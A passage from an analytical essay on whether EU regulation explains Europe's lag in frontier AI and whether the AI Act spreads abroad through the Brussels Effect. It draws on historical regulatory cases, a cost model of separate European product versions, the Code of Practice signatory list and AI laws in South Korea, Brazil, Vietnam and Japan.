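These cases also test Bradford's explanation. Canada has lenient bankruptcy laws, and she praises its immigration policy. Britain has the most developed capital markets in Europe. Japan has a single national market of more than 120 million people, most of whom share a language. Each country has at least one advantage that she says Europe lacks, but none has the full American combination. Her explanation is consistent with these cases if the causes work together, as Herbertson and colleagues believe, but that version is harder to disprove.

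The comparison shows that light AI rules are not enough to produce a frontier developer. It is very weak evidence on whether strict rules make one less likely, because almost every country lacks a frontier developer, whatever its rules. If a country had a 5 percent chance of having one under strict rules and a 10 percent chance under light rules, four lightly regulated countries would all lack one about 66 percent of the time. If light rules made no difference, the figure would be 81 percent. Observing four such countries therefore barely helps to tell whether light rules double the chance or have no effect.

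The four countries' rules were also not very different from the EU's when American companies took the lead, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. Britain applied the GDPR as an EU member and kept its own version after leaving. Japan's AI law is permissive, but Tomić and Dragičević note that EU regulation in general is no stricter than Japan's. Developers in all four countries must also follow the AI Act when they sell in the EU.

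### Are the other causes regulation too?

Critics of European regulation can accept most of Bradford's evidence and still reject her conclusion. Rules on dismissal, bankruptcy, pension investments and visas are all regulation, and so are the national requirements that divide the single market. If these hold Europe back, she has shifted most of the blame from digital law to other laws. The critics' complaint about regulation would still stand, because it isn't limited to digital rules.

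Policy researchers have made similar complaints. CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) lists fragmented and sometimes low-quality regulation among the main constraints on Europe's digital economy. ECIPE's *Competitive Harmonisation* criticizes two reform reports for discussing shortages of venture capital and skills without sufficiently addressing the underlying regulatory barriers.

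Bradford partly accepts the point. In her 2024 article, she mentions rigid labour law only as a further possible reason for the gap, but in a later piece for ProMarket, written after Draghi's report, she makes it a fifth main cause. She still maintains that abandoning digital regulation won't help Europe catch up. Her article was about digital law, and its narrower conclusion holds despite the objection, because repealing the AI Act would not make it cheaper to close a failed project in France.

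The broader claim that Europe needs less regulation doesn't follow either, because several of the proposed remedies would require new EU laws. *The Constitution of Innovation*, a reform proposal, recommends replacing directives, which each country writes into its own law, with regulations that apply uniformly. It also proposes a European company law, known as the "28th regime", that businesses could choose instead of a national one. EPICENTER also favours uniform regulations and a common company law.

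Some American advantages also depend on laws that restrict employers and lenders but make it easier to start companies and hire experienced people. California refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, which helps ideas spread between companies. American bankruptcy law limits what creditors can collect so that a failed founder can start again. Bradford's evidence therefore supports changing particular European laws more than it supports reducing the number of laws.

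## Whether past regulatory leaders were also leading inventors

Some influential technology rules came from places that led in the technology, and others from places that mostly imported it. Regulatory leadership can mean writing binding rules first or writing rules that other places follow.

### Places with a large industry

American drug regulation is the usual example of a country governing an industry it also led. *Governing Lipitor and Listerine* (Bach and Newman, 2008) traces formal regulation to a 1906 American law that gave the government a mandate to protect consumers from unsafe medicines. In 1937 a liquid medicine killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. Britain and Germany still relied on voluntary, industry-run reporting in the early 1960s, when thalidomide,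 a German morning sickness drug, caused severe birth defects in more than 8,000 children. The FDA had kept it off the American market. Both countries then moved towards the American system, and most foreign drug makers came to fear the FDA more than their own regulators.

Germany, not the United States, was the leading inventor of drugs when the United States began to regulate them. The medicine that killed Americans in 1937 contained a type of drug that came from German research. Even in 1990, according to Bach and Newman, drug companies spent about €8 billion on research in Europe and €5.3 billion in the United States. By 2001 the United States was ahead, with €26.4 billion to Europe's €18 billion, but European regulators had become equal partners in setting international standards. American influence over drug rules was therefore greatest while Europe had more of the research, and it declined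 as research grew faster in the United States. These figures show where companies did their research, not who owned the companies, so they probably understate the American role in 1990.

In aviation, the American invention came first, but European governments were quicker to regulate. The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in 1903. Britain passed a law on flying in 1911, and a convention signed in Paris in 1919 set common rules for licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and the federal government began licensing pilots only after a 1926 law. Foreign regulators came to rely on American certification after the Second World War, when American manufacturers dominated the airliner market. That trust weakened in March 2019, when China and the EU grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, before the United States did.

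British regulation of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) fits the pattern better. Robert Edwards, Patrick Steptoe and Jean Purdy developed the technique in England, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a national regulator and a ban on keeping embryos for research beyond 14 days. Parliament enacted both in 1990, and several other countries adopted the 14-day limit. The Australian state of Victoria had passed the first IVF law in 1984, and its capital, Melbourne, was also a leading centre of IVF research. The United States built a large fertility industry but never created a comparable national regulator.

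The EU's chemicals law of 2006, known as REACH, imposed heavy obligations on an industry in which Europe was a world leader. Germany's BASF was then the largest chemical company in the world by sales. Companies must register any chemical they make or import at a tonne or more a year, and supply data on its safety. In 2003 the leaders of Germany, France and Britain jointly urged the Commission to protect the industry's competitiveness. Three governments made a similar argument for AI developers 20 years later. The Commission softened its draft, but the law passed, and South Korea later adopted a similar one. Congress had passed the main US chemicals law in 1976, but the EU's was stricter.

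An industry's size may be a poor guide to its rules, as cosmetics show. The EU and the United States both have large cosmetics companies and export more cosmetics than they import. The EU keeps binding lists of banned and permitted ingredients, while the United States, when Bach and Newman wrote, left most ingredients to an industry-run scheme. The ten South-East Asian countries in ASEAN copied the European lists in 2003, and China banned many of the same substances in 2007. Many American companies found it cheaper to follow the European rules everywhere than to make separate products.

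### Places that mostly bought the technology

California's rules on car emissions look like an inventor regulating itself only at the level of the whole country. The large American carmakers were based in Michigan, while the smog was in California, where a scientist traced it largely to cars in the early 1950s. The state set the country's first exhaust standards in 1966, and Congress later let it keep standards stricter than the federal ones. Californians would breathe the cleaner air, while much of the cost would fall on companies and shareholders elsewhere, so the state had the same incentive to be strict as a country without a car industry.

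The first data protection laws are clearer examples of regulation by governments whose own industries did not lead in invention. The West German state of Hesse passed the first in October 1970, to govern its own public authorities, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. American companies dominated computing in both countries. Siemens, a leading German manufacturer, had 14 percent of the German computer market in 1970, up from about 2 percent in 1960, according to a Council of Europe document. In Hans Andersin's account of Nordic computing, IBM soon beat its competitors, largely because its customers were loyal. IBM still led in Europe in the 1980s, when Time reported that it had done more business there in a year than its nine largest rivals combined.

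Sweden had instead become an unusually heavy user of computers. In *When Computers Became Dangerous*, Ilshammar (2007) describes how the Swedish tax and social insurance authorities computerised their records during the 1960s. Every resident had a personal code number, which made it easy to link files. Swedish law also gave the public access to official documents, so companies could buy personal data from the state, for instance to send advertising.

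Ilshammar counted proposals and questions about computers in the Swedish parliament and found that their tone changed abruptly from mostly favourable in 1969 to much more critical in 1970. The national census of October 1970 turned concern about computers into a public controversy, although its questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965. Critics feared that officials could combine ordinary details from several files into a revealing picture of a person's life. Sweden's 1973 law therefore required special permission for computerised records about people and created an inspectorate to supervise those records.

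Swedes borrowed some of their arguments from the United States, where a debate about privacy had begun earlier in the 1960s. Ilshammar compares the importance of *Privacy and Freedom*, a 1967 book by the American lawyer Alan Westin, to that of *Silent Spring* for environmentalists. But Congress never passed a general privacy law for American companies. Sweden's example suggests that people demand rules for a technology only after their country uses it widely, even if it was invented elsewhere. It also fits poorly with the idea that Europeans regulate at foreigners' expense, because Sweden's law mainly burdened the Swedish authorities and companies that kept the records.

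Genetically modified crops complicate the claim that Europe regulates what others invent. A team at Ghent University in Belgium, led by Marc Van Montagu and Jeff Schell, was one of the groups that first put working foreign genes into plants in the early 1980s. The others were American, as were most of the companies and farmers who later turned the method into an industry. The EU passed a law on releasing modified organisms in 1990, before any food from such a crop was on sale, and it approved no new crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to the United States, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. Europe therefore lacked an industry partly because it resisted the crops, though the lack of an industry may also have contributed to that resistance.

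### What the cases can and cannot show

The table sorts these cases by whether the place that made the rules had a large industry of its own at the time.

| | Early or strict rules | Late or light rules |
|---|---|---|
| Large domestic industry | American drugs; British IVF; EU chemicals; EU cosmetics | German drugs before the 1960s; American aviation before 1926; American IVF; American data privacy; American modified crops |
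| Small domestic industry | Data protection in Hesse and Sweden; Californian car emissions; EU modified crops | Most countries, for most technologies |

Every combination occurs, so a large industry is neither necessary for early or strict rules nor enough to produce them. The number of cases in each combination doesn't show how common that combination is, because researchers write about rules that became famous. Hardly anyone studies countries that neither made a technology nor regulated it early, though most countries are in that position.

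Looking only at the countries that regulated early can reverse the conclusion. Suppose five countries have an industry and one of them regulates early, while 190 have no industry and two of them regulate early. A country with the industry is then 19 times as likely to regulate early as a country without it (20 percent against about 1 percent), even though two of the three early regulators have no industry. To estimate the real rate, someone would have to draw technologies at random and record who invented, sold and regulated each one.

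### The California effect

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a large market with strict rules can pull other places towards its standards. He called this the "California effect", after the state's exhaust standards. Carmakers redesign their cars to keep Californian buyers. Once they have paid for the redesign, they have less reason to oppose the same standard elsewhere, and may even want it if their rivals haven't yet redesigned their own cars. German carmakers, for example, were already building cleaner cars for the American market when European governments debated stricter standards in the 1980s.

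Domestic companies can also push their government's rules abroad. Bach and Newman (2005), in *Even Giants Need a Club*, note that Vogel's account includes alliances between activists, who want a cleaner world, and local producers, who want foreign competitors to bear the same costs. These alliances can work only if foreign companies want to sell in that market. California is such a market, with 39 million people and, according to NPR (2022), about one-eighth of US consumer spending in 2020.

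Tests of the California effect have had mixed results. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* compares emission standards in many developing countries and finds that those that exported more cars and car parts to countries with strict standards tended to have stricter standards themselves, as Vogel's theory predicts. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, examined what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California.

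The studies' results may differ because they measured different things. A car must meet California's standard before a dealer can sell it there, wherever the factory is. Spending on pollution control includes equipment for factories, and a factory in Ohio can usually sell to Californians without meeting California's limits on smoke. If so, the effect is strong for rules about a product and weak for rules about how a company makes it. In either case, the regulator's power comes from its consumers, so it doesn't need its own inventors.

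### The shift around 1990

In *The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), a summary of his book of the same name, Vogel also finds that American rules on health, safety and the environment were generally stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990. His examples include pesticides, car exhausts, chemicals and new drugs. After about 1990, the EU was more likely to adopt the stricter rule, for instance on hormones in beef, genetically modified crops, chemicals, cosmetics and climate change.

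Changes in invention explain little of this shift. Europe fell behind mainly in computing, whereas most of Vogel's examples concern food, chemicals and pollution. Europe still had large chemical and cosmetics industries when it tightened its rules on them. The United States was a leading inventor both before and after 1990, so its inventiveness can't explain why it became less willing to adopt strict rules. Genetically modified crops fit the explanation better, because American companies led that industry by the late 1990s. Drugs fit it only in timing. European drug regulators grew stronger in the 1990s, as America overtook Europe in research spending, but through reforms that began in 1965, after thalidomide.

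Vogel gives three related causes. The first is public pressure. Alarms about health and the environment became more frequent and more intense in Europe, while Americans grew more satisfied with their existing rules.

Politicians' preferences changed too. Until 1990 Republicans often supported strict American rules, and some of the largest expansions of environmental law came under Presidents Nixon and George H. W. Bush. Congressional Republicans turned against such laws in the mid-1990s. In Europe, politicians on the right often continued to support them, and the EU tied the growth of its single market to higher standards. Austria, Finland and Sweden, three of the countries that pressed hardest for strict rules, joined the EU in 1995.

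Vogel's remaining cause is how officials judged evidence. American procedures increasingly required detailed risk assessments, to avoid restricting something safe. After several failures that the public blamed on lax rules, European officials worried more about permitting something harmful. They increasingly used the precautionary principle to ban or delay technologies whose risks were uncertain.

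Other researchers dispute the size of the shift. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) objected in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* that earlier studies had drawn broad conclusions from a few prominent cases. They compiled a list of 2,878 risks, drew 100 at random and judged which side regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. For each year, they scored a risk 1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equal or the evidence was unclear.

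The average did not differ significantly from zero over the whole period. Between the first five years and the last five, it moved towards Europe by 0.06, after adjusting for how confident the researchers were in each judgement. This is equivalent to three of the 100 risks switching from stricter American to stricter European rules. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14, but only five risks made the complete switch that Vogel describes. Another 33 showed no difference throughout, though the researchers found no information about any rules for 12 of these.

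Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues replied to Vogel and other critics in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013). They pointed to risks on which America had become more cautious than Europe, including mad cow disease, fine particles in the air and smoking. They also disputed Vogel's dates. American presidents had ordered officials to weigh costs and benefits of new rules at least a decade before 1990, and the EU adopted a similar practice from 2001. If such analysis restrains regulators, it should have restrained American regulators earlier, and European regulators later, than Vogel's account requires.

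The random sample is better evidence about how Europe treats a typical risk, and it gives little support to the idea that Europeans became much more cautious generally. But it weights every risk equally, so a law covering a whole industry can count no more than a rule about a minor hazard. It also measures only what the rules required on paper. Vogel's cases are more informative about leadership, because foreign governments and companies are most likely to follow large, prominent laws. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, he notes that several American states adopted rules like Europe's, which left the once unified US market increasingly fragmented.

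### Market size and regulatory capacity

Political scientists who study which places' rules spread have mostly argued about two other predictors, market size and the strength of regulators. Daniel Drezner of Tufts University argues for market size in Cato Unbound (2007). He says that governments with very large markets, which then meant the United States and the EU, write the rules that others follow. If the two agree, they can set rules for the world, but if they disagree and changing course would be costly for both, the world splits between their rules. One of his main examples is genetically modified crops. The United States dominated production but could not change Europe's rules, and other countries divided between the two systems.

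Bach and Newman reply that a large market gives a government only potential power. To use it, the government needs "regulatory capacity", meaning the ability to write rules, check whether companies obey them and punish those that don't. This requires expert staff, legal powers such as excluding a product from the market, and enough coordination for regulators to act together.

One study used financial markets and data privacy to test whether market size or regulatory institutions better explain influence over other countries' rules. The US financial regulator began exporting its rules between 1983 and 1991, while the American stock market shrank from almost five times the size of the main European markets to less than twice their size. If size were decisive, American influence should have fallen in those years. Europe gained influence only later, after its countries had created independent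 regulators and coordinated them, even though its markets had stopped catching up.

The United States had a larger online market than Europe, but Europe had more influence on other countries' privacy rules. In 2000, the United States accounted for about 73 percent of the world's online sales to consumers and Europe for 13 percent. By 2005, nearly 30 countries had followed the European model, including Japan, Canada and Australia, which had previously shared the American approach. European privacy agencies had experienced staff and could block transfers of data to countries with weak protection, whereas the United States had no dedicated agency. American officials did better in a dispute over airline passenger records, where they had strong border powers and could block flights. The EU agreed to hand over some of the data.

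Drezner could answer that market size should be measured by the whole economy rather than by online sales. An American bank or hotel chain that wanted European customers had to consider the whole European economy, which was about as large as America's. The privacy case is therefore better evidence against theories based on the size of one industry than against his. Still, he would have expected two rival camps of similar strength, whereas most rich countries joined the European one.

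The next table compares these predictors with the outcome in five cases. Research spending stands in for invention in the rows on drugs.

| Case | Led in invention | Larger market | Stronger regulators | Whose rules spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1990 | Europe | Europe | United States | American |
| Drugs, early 2000s | United States | United States | Similar | Both |
| Cosmetics, 2000s | Unclear | Europe | Europe | European |
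| Data privacy, around 2000 | United States | United States (online sales) | Europe | European |
| Modified crops, 2000s | United States | Similar | Similar | Both, in different countries |

The strength of regulators matches the outcome in all five rows, while market size matches it in two and invention in none. This exaggerates the advantage of regulatory capacity, because Bach and Newman chose four of the cases and described them in support of their own theory. Capacity is also harder to measure than sales or research spending, and a scholar who already knows that a regulator was influential may tend to call it strong. The mismatch between invention and the outcome is more convincing, because in the drug and privacy cases the side that was behind in invention had at least as much influence over the rules.

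Invention might still help regulators indirectly, if a domestic industry trains the experts they hire or enlarges the market they control. But a jurisdiction can have a large market and capable regulators without being a leading inventor. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) includes both among the main conditions under which EU rules for AI would spread, but does not include a leading AI industry.

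Regulatory capacity is a better explanation of whose rules spread than of who first decides to regulate. A strong agency usually exists because a government chose to regulate years earlier, often after a scandal, and it can take decades to build. The EU's first law on medicines came in 1965, but national governments used exemptions to delay later attempts at a common system. The EU did not agree to create a central agency and a common procedure for approving innovative drugs until 1993.

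## How market access carries rules to developers abroad

The AI Act covers a foreign developer only in its dealings with the EU. The developer may still follow the Act everywhere if that costs less than keeping a separate version for Europe. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels Effect, and she calls the effect de jure when other governments copy an EU law.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that companies apply an EU rule worldwide only if five conditions hold. The EU market must be too large to give up. The EU must have the expertise and legal powers to enforce the rule. The rule must be stricter than those elsewhere, since otherwise companies would have nothing to change abroad. The rule must also be hard to escape. A hedge fund can move its assets out of the EU to avoid a rule on financial products, but few people would leave the EU to use a better chatbot. Finally,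 making one version of a product for the whole world must be cheaper or easier than making two.

For privacy, companies have often behaved as she predicts. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 survey in which 58 percent of popular websites let American users erase their data and move it to another service, two of the GDPR's main rights. About four in ten did not, so the Brussels Effect is incomplete even in its best-known example.

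In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, legal scholars Mei and Broyde (2025) object to Bradford's reading of such figures. They argue that she treats companies' obedience as endorsement of European values, when it is "compelled imitation" by firms that fear exclusion or fines. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has paid or faces more than €2.5 billion in GDPR fines. Their objection is about whether the EU's influence is legitimate, so it could be right even if Bradford's economics are too. Some of their examples don't show EU rules spreading. Google offers Europeans a choice of browser and Meta stores European data locally, but neither change does much for users elsewhere.

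Siegmann and Anderljung adapted Bradford's theory to AI in 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft. They added that a rule spreads more easily in an industry with a few large multinational companies, because these can all adopt it together without losing customers to a less scrupulous rival. Google and Facebook, for example, applied an EU code on hate speech worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung also replaced Bradford's last condition with a comparison of costs, which makes it possible to predict that one part of a law will spread while another stays in Europe.

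### One version or two

A company facing a new EU rule has to decide whether to keep selling in the EU. If it does, it can sell the compliant version everywhere or sell a different version outside the EU (differentiation).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could earn 100 outside the EU with its existing product. If it sold the compliant version there instead, it would lose 3 in sales because some customers prefer the original, and pay 4 more in running costs, perhaps for staff to oversee the system, leaving 93. The one-off cost of designing the compliant version doesn't affect this comparison, since the company has to pay it anyway to stay in Europe.

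If the company keeps two versions, it avoids those losses but spends 1 on telling European customers from others and on separate paperwork. It also spends D on maintaining the second version, so it earns 99 − D. Selling one version is better when

93 > 99 − D, or D > 6

| Change the rule requires | D | Earnings outside the EU with one version | Earnings outside the EU with two versions | Better choice |
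|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label that users see | 1 | 93 | 98 | Two versions |
| A change to how the model is trained | 15 | 93 | 84 | One version |

The cost of making a separate version for a regulated market depends mostly on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. A company can add a label at the end of development and show it only to visitors with European internet addresses. Tesla once used a software update to restrict its driver-assistance system only in Europe. But if a rule changes the data a model is trained on, the company may have to train a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung call this kind of early split "early forking".

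The table uses the same cost for applying either change worldwide, though the costs would probably differ. If the label reduced sales by only 0.5 and cost 0.5 to run, using it everywhere would leave 99, slightly more than the 98 from keeping two versions. A cheap change can therefore spread too, particularly if customers like it.

In the same example, a company that left Europe would still earn 100 elsewhere. If it stays and makes the training change worldwide, it gives up 7 of that, so staying is worthwhile only if its European business earns at least 7 after the cost of compliance. For the label, the European business needs to earn only 2. Rules that are hard to confine to Europe are therefore the most likely to spread, but they also give foreign companies the most reason to leave or to fight the rules.

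The EU's influence weakens as a company's business elsewhere grows, because the lost sales and running costs of a single version rise with the number of customers, while much of the cost of a second version is fixed. If the company's business outside the EU tripled, one version would cost it 21 there. Keeping two would still cost about 16, so the company would limit even the training change to Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU accounted for 5 to 20 percent of world spending on AI in 2022, a range too wide to show how close any company was to the point where two versions become cheaper. Frontier training has become much more expensive since then, which raises D.

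### The duties for frontier models

Under the Code of Practice, developers of the most powerful models describe in a safety framework how they test for serious dangers and reduce them. This duty should spread easily beyond the EU, because a test result applies to the model wherever customers use it. A developer that learned through EU-required testing that its model could help someone make a weapon would also find it hard to justify ignoring the problem in other countries.

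OpenAI has done roughly what the theory predicts. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under a Californian law and the public summary that the EU Code requires. It is less clear how much the EU changed OpenAI's practices. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it wrote that its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, was still the foundation and that some of its internal practices go beyond the law.

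The Code borrowed from the industry. The Commission describes its safety chapter as a set of "state-of-the-art practices", and *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's measures with what companies were already doing. If a European rule matches an American company's existing policy, the fact that the company applies the policy worldwide is poor evidence of a Brussels Effect. The rule might still stop the company from dropping the policy later.

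Documentation is also easy to reuse. Developers must record how they built and tested a model, give the record to the AI Office on request and pass some of it to companies that build on the model. Siegmann and Anderljung expected developers to offer such documents outside Europe too, since some customers would appreciate them and few would object. But developers can keep confidential anything they write only for the AI Office, so a business in Brazil may gain nothing from it.

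The copyright duty is the closest to the training change in the table. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets many rights holders refuse to have their work mined for data. Developers that sign the Code's copyright chapter promise not to get around paywalls and to obey the standard instructions that websites use to turn away crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. A developer that wanted to use the refused pages for its non-European customers would have to train a second model, which could cost hundreds of millions of euros for a frontier model. Unless the pages made the model much better, it would make more financial sense to leave them out for everyone.

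This should be among the duties most likely to spread, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. They would need to know which pages a developer left out and why, and the largest developers disclose little about their training data. The Code also calls for developers to stop their models from reproducing protected works. Developers can do that with an output filter that they switch on only in Europe.

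It hardly makes sense for a developer to publish the public summary of training data only for Europeans, because once it is public, an author in New York can also read it and use it in a lawsuit. The information can therefore spread beyond Europe even if the developer doesn't change its product.

Labeling of AI-generated content may or may not spread beyond Europe, depending on the type of label. Companies can easily limit a visible notice to Europe. An invisible mark that software can detect is built into the system that makes the image or recording, so many companies will find it simpler to leave it on everywhere. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its work on provenance, or tracing where content came from, in line with the EU's rules. China also requires labels, so a company that marks everything it generates may be responding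 to several governments.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code in July 2025 and approved it soon afterwards. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies that signed could expect smaller fines and less scrutiny. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, although the Code is voluntary.

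In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and 12 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and all other large Chinese developers |

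TechInformed reported more than 25 signatories soon after the Code came out, so the list has shrunk, but the leading American developers that signed at the start are all still on it. Meta called the Code too restrictive and complained that Europe was heading "down the wrong path". xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach". xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

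xAI's choice fits the comparison of costs. It accepted a safety chapter that resembles what frontier developers already do, and rejected a copyright chapter that could affect the training of every model it sells anywhere. Meta's refusal of everything fits less well. Both companies may also have been expressing a political opinion, since each had publicly criticised European regulation before.

The three leading American developers all signed the Code, which suggests that they thought the European market worth the trouble. Signing doesn't show that they follow the Code outside Europe. It also doesn't show how well they follow it within Europe, since the Commission's powers to enforce these duties began only on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties still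 rest on what developers declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

The absence of Chinese companies is less surprising. Siegmann and Anderljung expected little de facto effect on China, because its largest technology companies sold mostly at home or already made different products for foreigners. That is less true of AI now, because many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, including Europeans. A developer can't easily publish one version for Europe and another for everyone else, since a licence that forbids Europeans to use a model doesn't stop them from downloading it.

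### What companies say about the Act

The broadest evidence on the Act's reach comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, most of which use AI rather than develop it. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47 percent of the companies that cite the Act in their public disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The Act also covers foreign companies that sell or use AI in the EU, as the article later explains, so the data don't support the article's opening claim that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act.

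The 47 percent is also a share of a small group. Only 13 percent of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those, about 205 companies, cited the Act. Roughly 96 of those 205 are based outside the EU, or 3 percent of the whole sample, and about 34 of the 96 are American. The foundation describes the effect as "not yet broad-based".

A company can cite a law in its annual report without changing any product. Only 12.4 percent of all the companies in the study had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to carry out the reviews. The study shows that lawyers and executives outside Europe are paying attention to the Act, but it can't show whether a job applicant in Chicago gets fairer treatment as a result.

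The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that other companies redesigned only their European services, made versions specifically for Europe, or challenged the EU in court. It nevertheless says that it is too early to dismiss the Brussels Effect.

### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

A company may also launch a product elsewhere and bring it to Europe months later, or never. The best-known delays have causes other than the AI Act, though critics often blame it.

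| Product | What happened | Main legal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Opened in most countries in May 2023, in the EU in July | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta postponed its European launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached Americans in October 2024 and EU users the following spring | Competition |
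| Meta's Llama models that process images | Licences from September 2024 exclude developers based in the EU | Unclear, probably privacy |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Opened in the United States in December 2024, in the EU at the end of February 2025 | Unclear |

Ireland's data protection authority supervises many American technology companies in Europe because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Under the GDPR, it asked Google for more information about Bard's effect on privacy before the launch, and asked Meta to stop training AI on Europeans' public posts.

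Apple said it held the product back because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open parts of their systems to rivals. It argued that opening its systems could weaken the security of its devices. Apple was also fighting the law, so it had an interest in showing customers what they might lose because of it. Its explanation is evidence of why it held the product back, but not independent evidence that the law left it no alternative.

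When Meta decided to withhold its image models, it complained that European regulation was unpredictable. Its dispute with Ireland over training data had begun only weeks earlier, so privacy law is the most likely cause. OpenAI didn't name a particular law when it delayed Sora in the EU. The tool was also unavailable at first in Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act doesn't apply, so the Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

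All five delays began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Companies may have been preparing for those duties, but launching would not yet have breached them. Repealing the Act would therefore have done little for Europeans waiting for these five products, though later delays could have different causes.

Competition law can also keep AI products available. Meta barred rival AI assistants from WhatsApp and later offered to readmit them for a fee. The European Commission ordered Meta to restore the previous terms for up to three years while it investigates, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

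Threats to leave have been more common than departures. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI later signed the whole Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Meta stayed in Europe without signing. This supports the view that the market is too valuable to abandon, but the threats may have helped weaken the Act. Lawmakers were still negotiating it when Altman spoke, and the final version was less strict on general-purpose models than the Parliament had wanted.

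Delays matter for the theory because they fall between its two main outcomes. A company that waits six months stays in Europe and eventually complies, but its European customers have an older product until then. If it uses those months to build a separate European version, people elsewhere gain no protection. Companies and officials can also withhold models for other reasons, and governments have begun to order companies to do so.

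### AI laws in other countries

EU rules can spread further when foreign governments adopt them than when only companies do, because a law also binds local businesses that never sell to Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways this could happen. A government may think the EU's law is a good model. The EU may promote its rules in international organisations. Multinational companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules abroad, as in Vogel's California effect. Or the EU may attach conditions to trade.

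They thought the first of these was plausible for AI and the last implausible. They found only one EU measure that had clearly spread through lobbying, a voluntary scheme for environmental management, although the lobbying route sounds convincing.

Several Asian and Latin American countries have since written AI laws, and some resemble the EU's.

| Law | Similar to the AI Act | Different from the AI Act |
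|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as hiring and loans; labels; safety duties for models above a computing threshold | No list of banned uses; threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations; fines below €20,000, with at least a year's grace |
| Brazil's bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024 | Bans some uses; stricter duties for high-risk systems; large fines | Would make developers pay for copyrighted works used in training; stronger rights for people whom AI decisions affect |
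| Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026 | Sorts systems by risk; checks on some high-risk systems before use; labels | Also sets up a state fund for developing AI |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 | Very little | No risk categories and no fines; relies on guidance and voluntary cooperation |

South Korea's law keeps much of the structure of the EU's but is much weaker. The EU's maximum fine of 7 percent of worldwide turnover could cost a large American developer billions of euros, while South Korea's maximum would be negligible for such a company. Much of the Korean law is also about helping the country's substantial AI industry grow. Brazil's senators, who had fewer domestic developers to protect, went beyond the EU on copyright. These cases fit the argument that who owns the industry affects how strict a government wants to be. Vietnam fits less well, because it combined controls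 modelled partly on Europe's with subsidies for an industry it hopes to build.

Siegmann and Anderljung point out that governments may pass similar laws because they face the same problem, not because one copied another. The lower house of Brazil's Congress, for example, approved an AI bill in September 2021, five months after the Commission's proposal and nearly three years before the EU adopted its law. But the details of a law can reveal some influence. Lawmakers anywhere might think of regulating AI in hiring, but they are less likely to come up independently with a system that ranks AI uses by risk and bans those in the highest category.

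Japan shows that a close trading partner of the EU can choose not to copy the AI Act. A similar law in Japan would have helped exporters only a little, since they have to follow the AI Act in the EU anyway, and would have burdened companies that sell only at home.

The EU is also still trying to spread its approach through diplomacy. Uuk cites a November 2026 Financial Times report that the EU had renewed its push for a global AI agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, hoping that Donald Trump's midterm losses would make one easier to reach.

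### Who gains when a government copies

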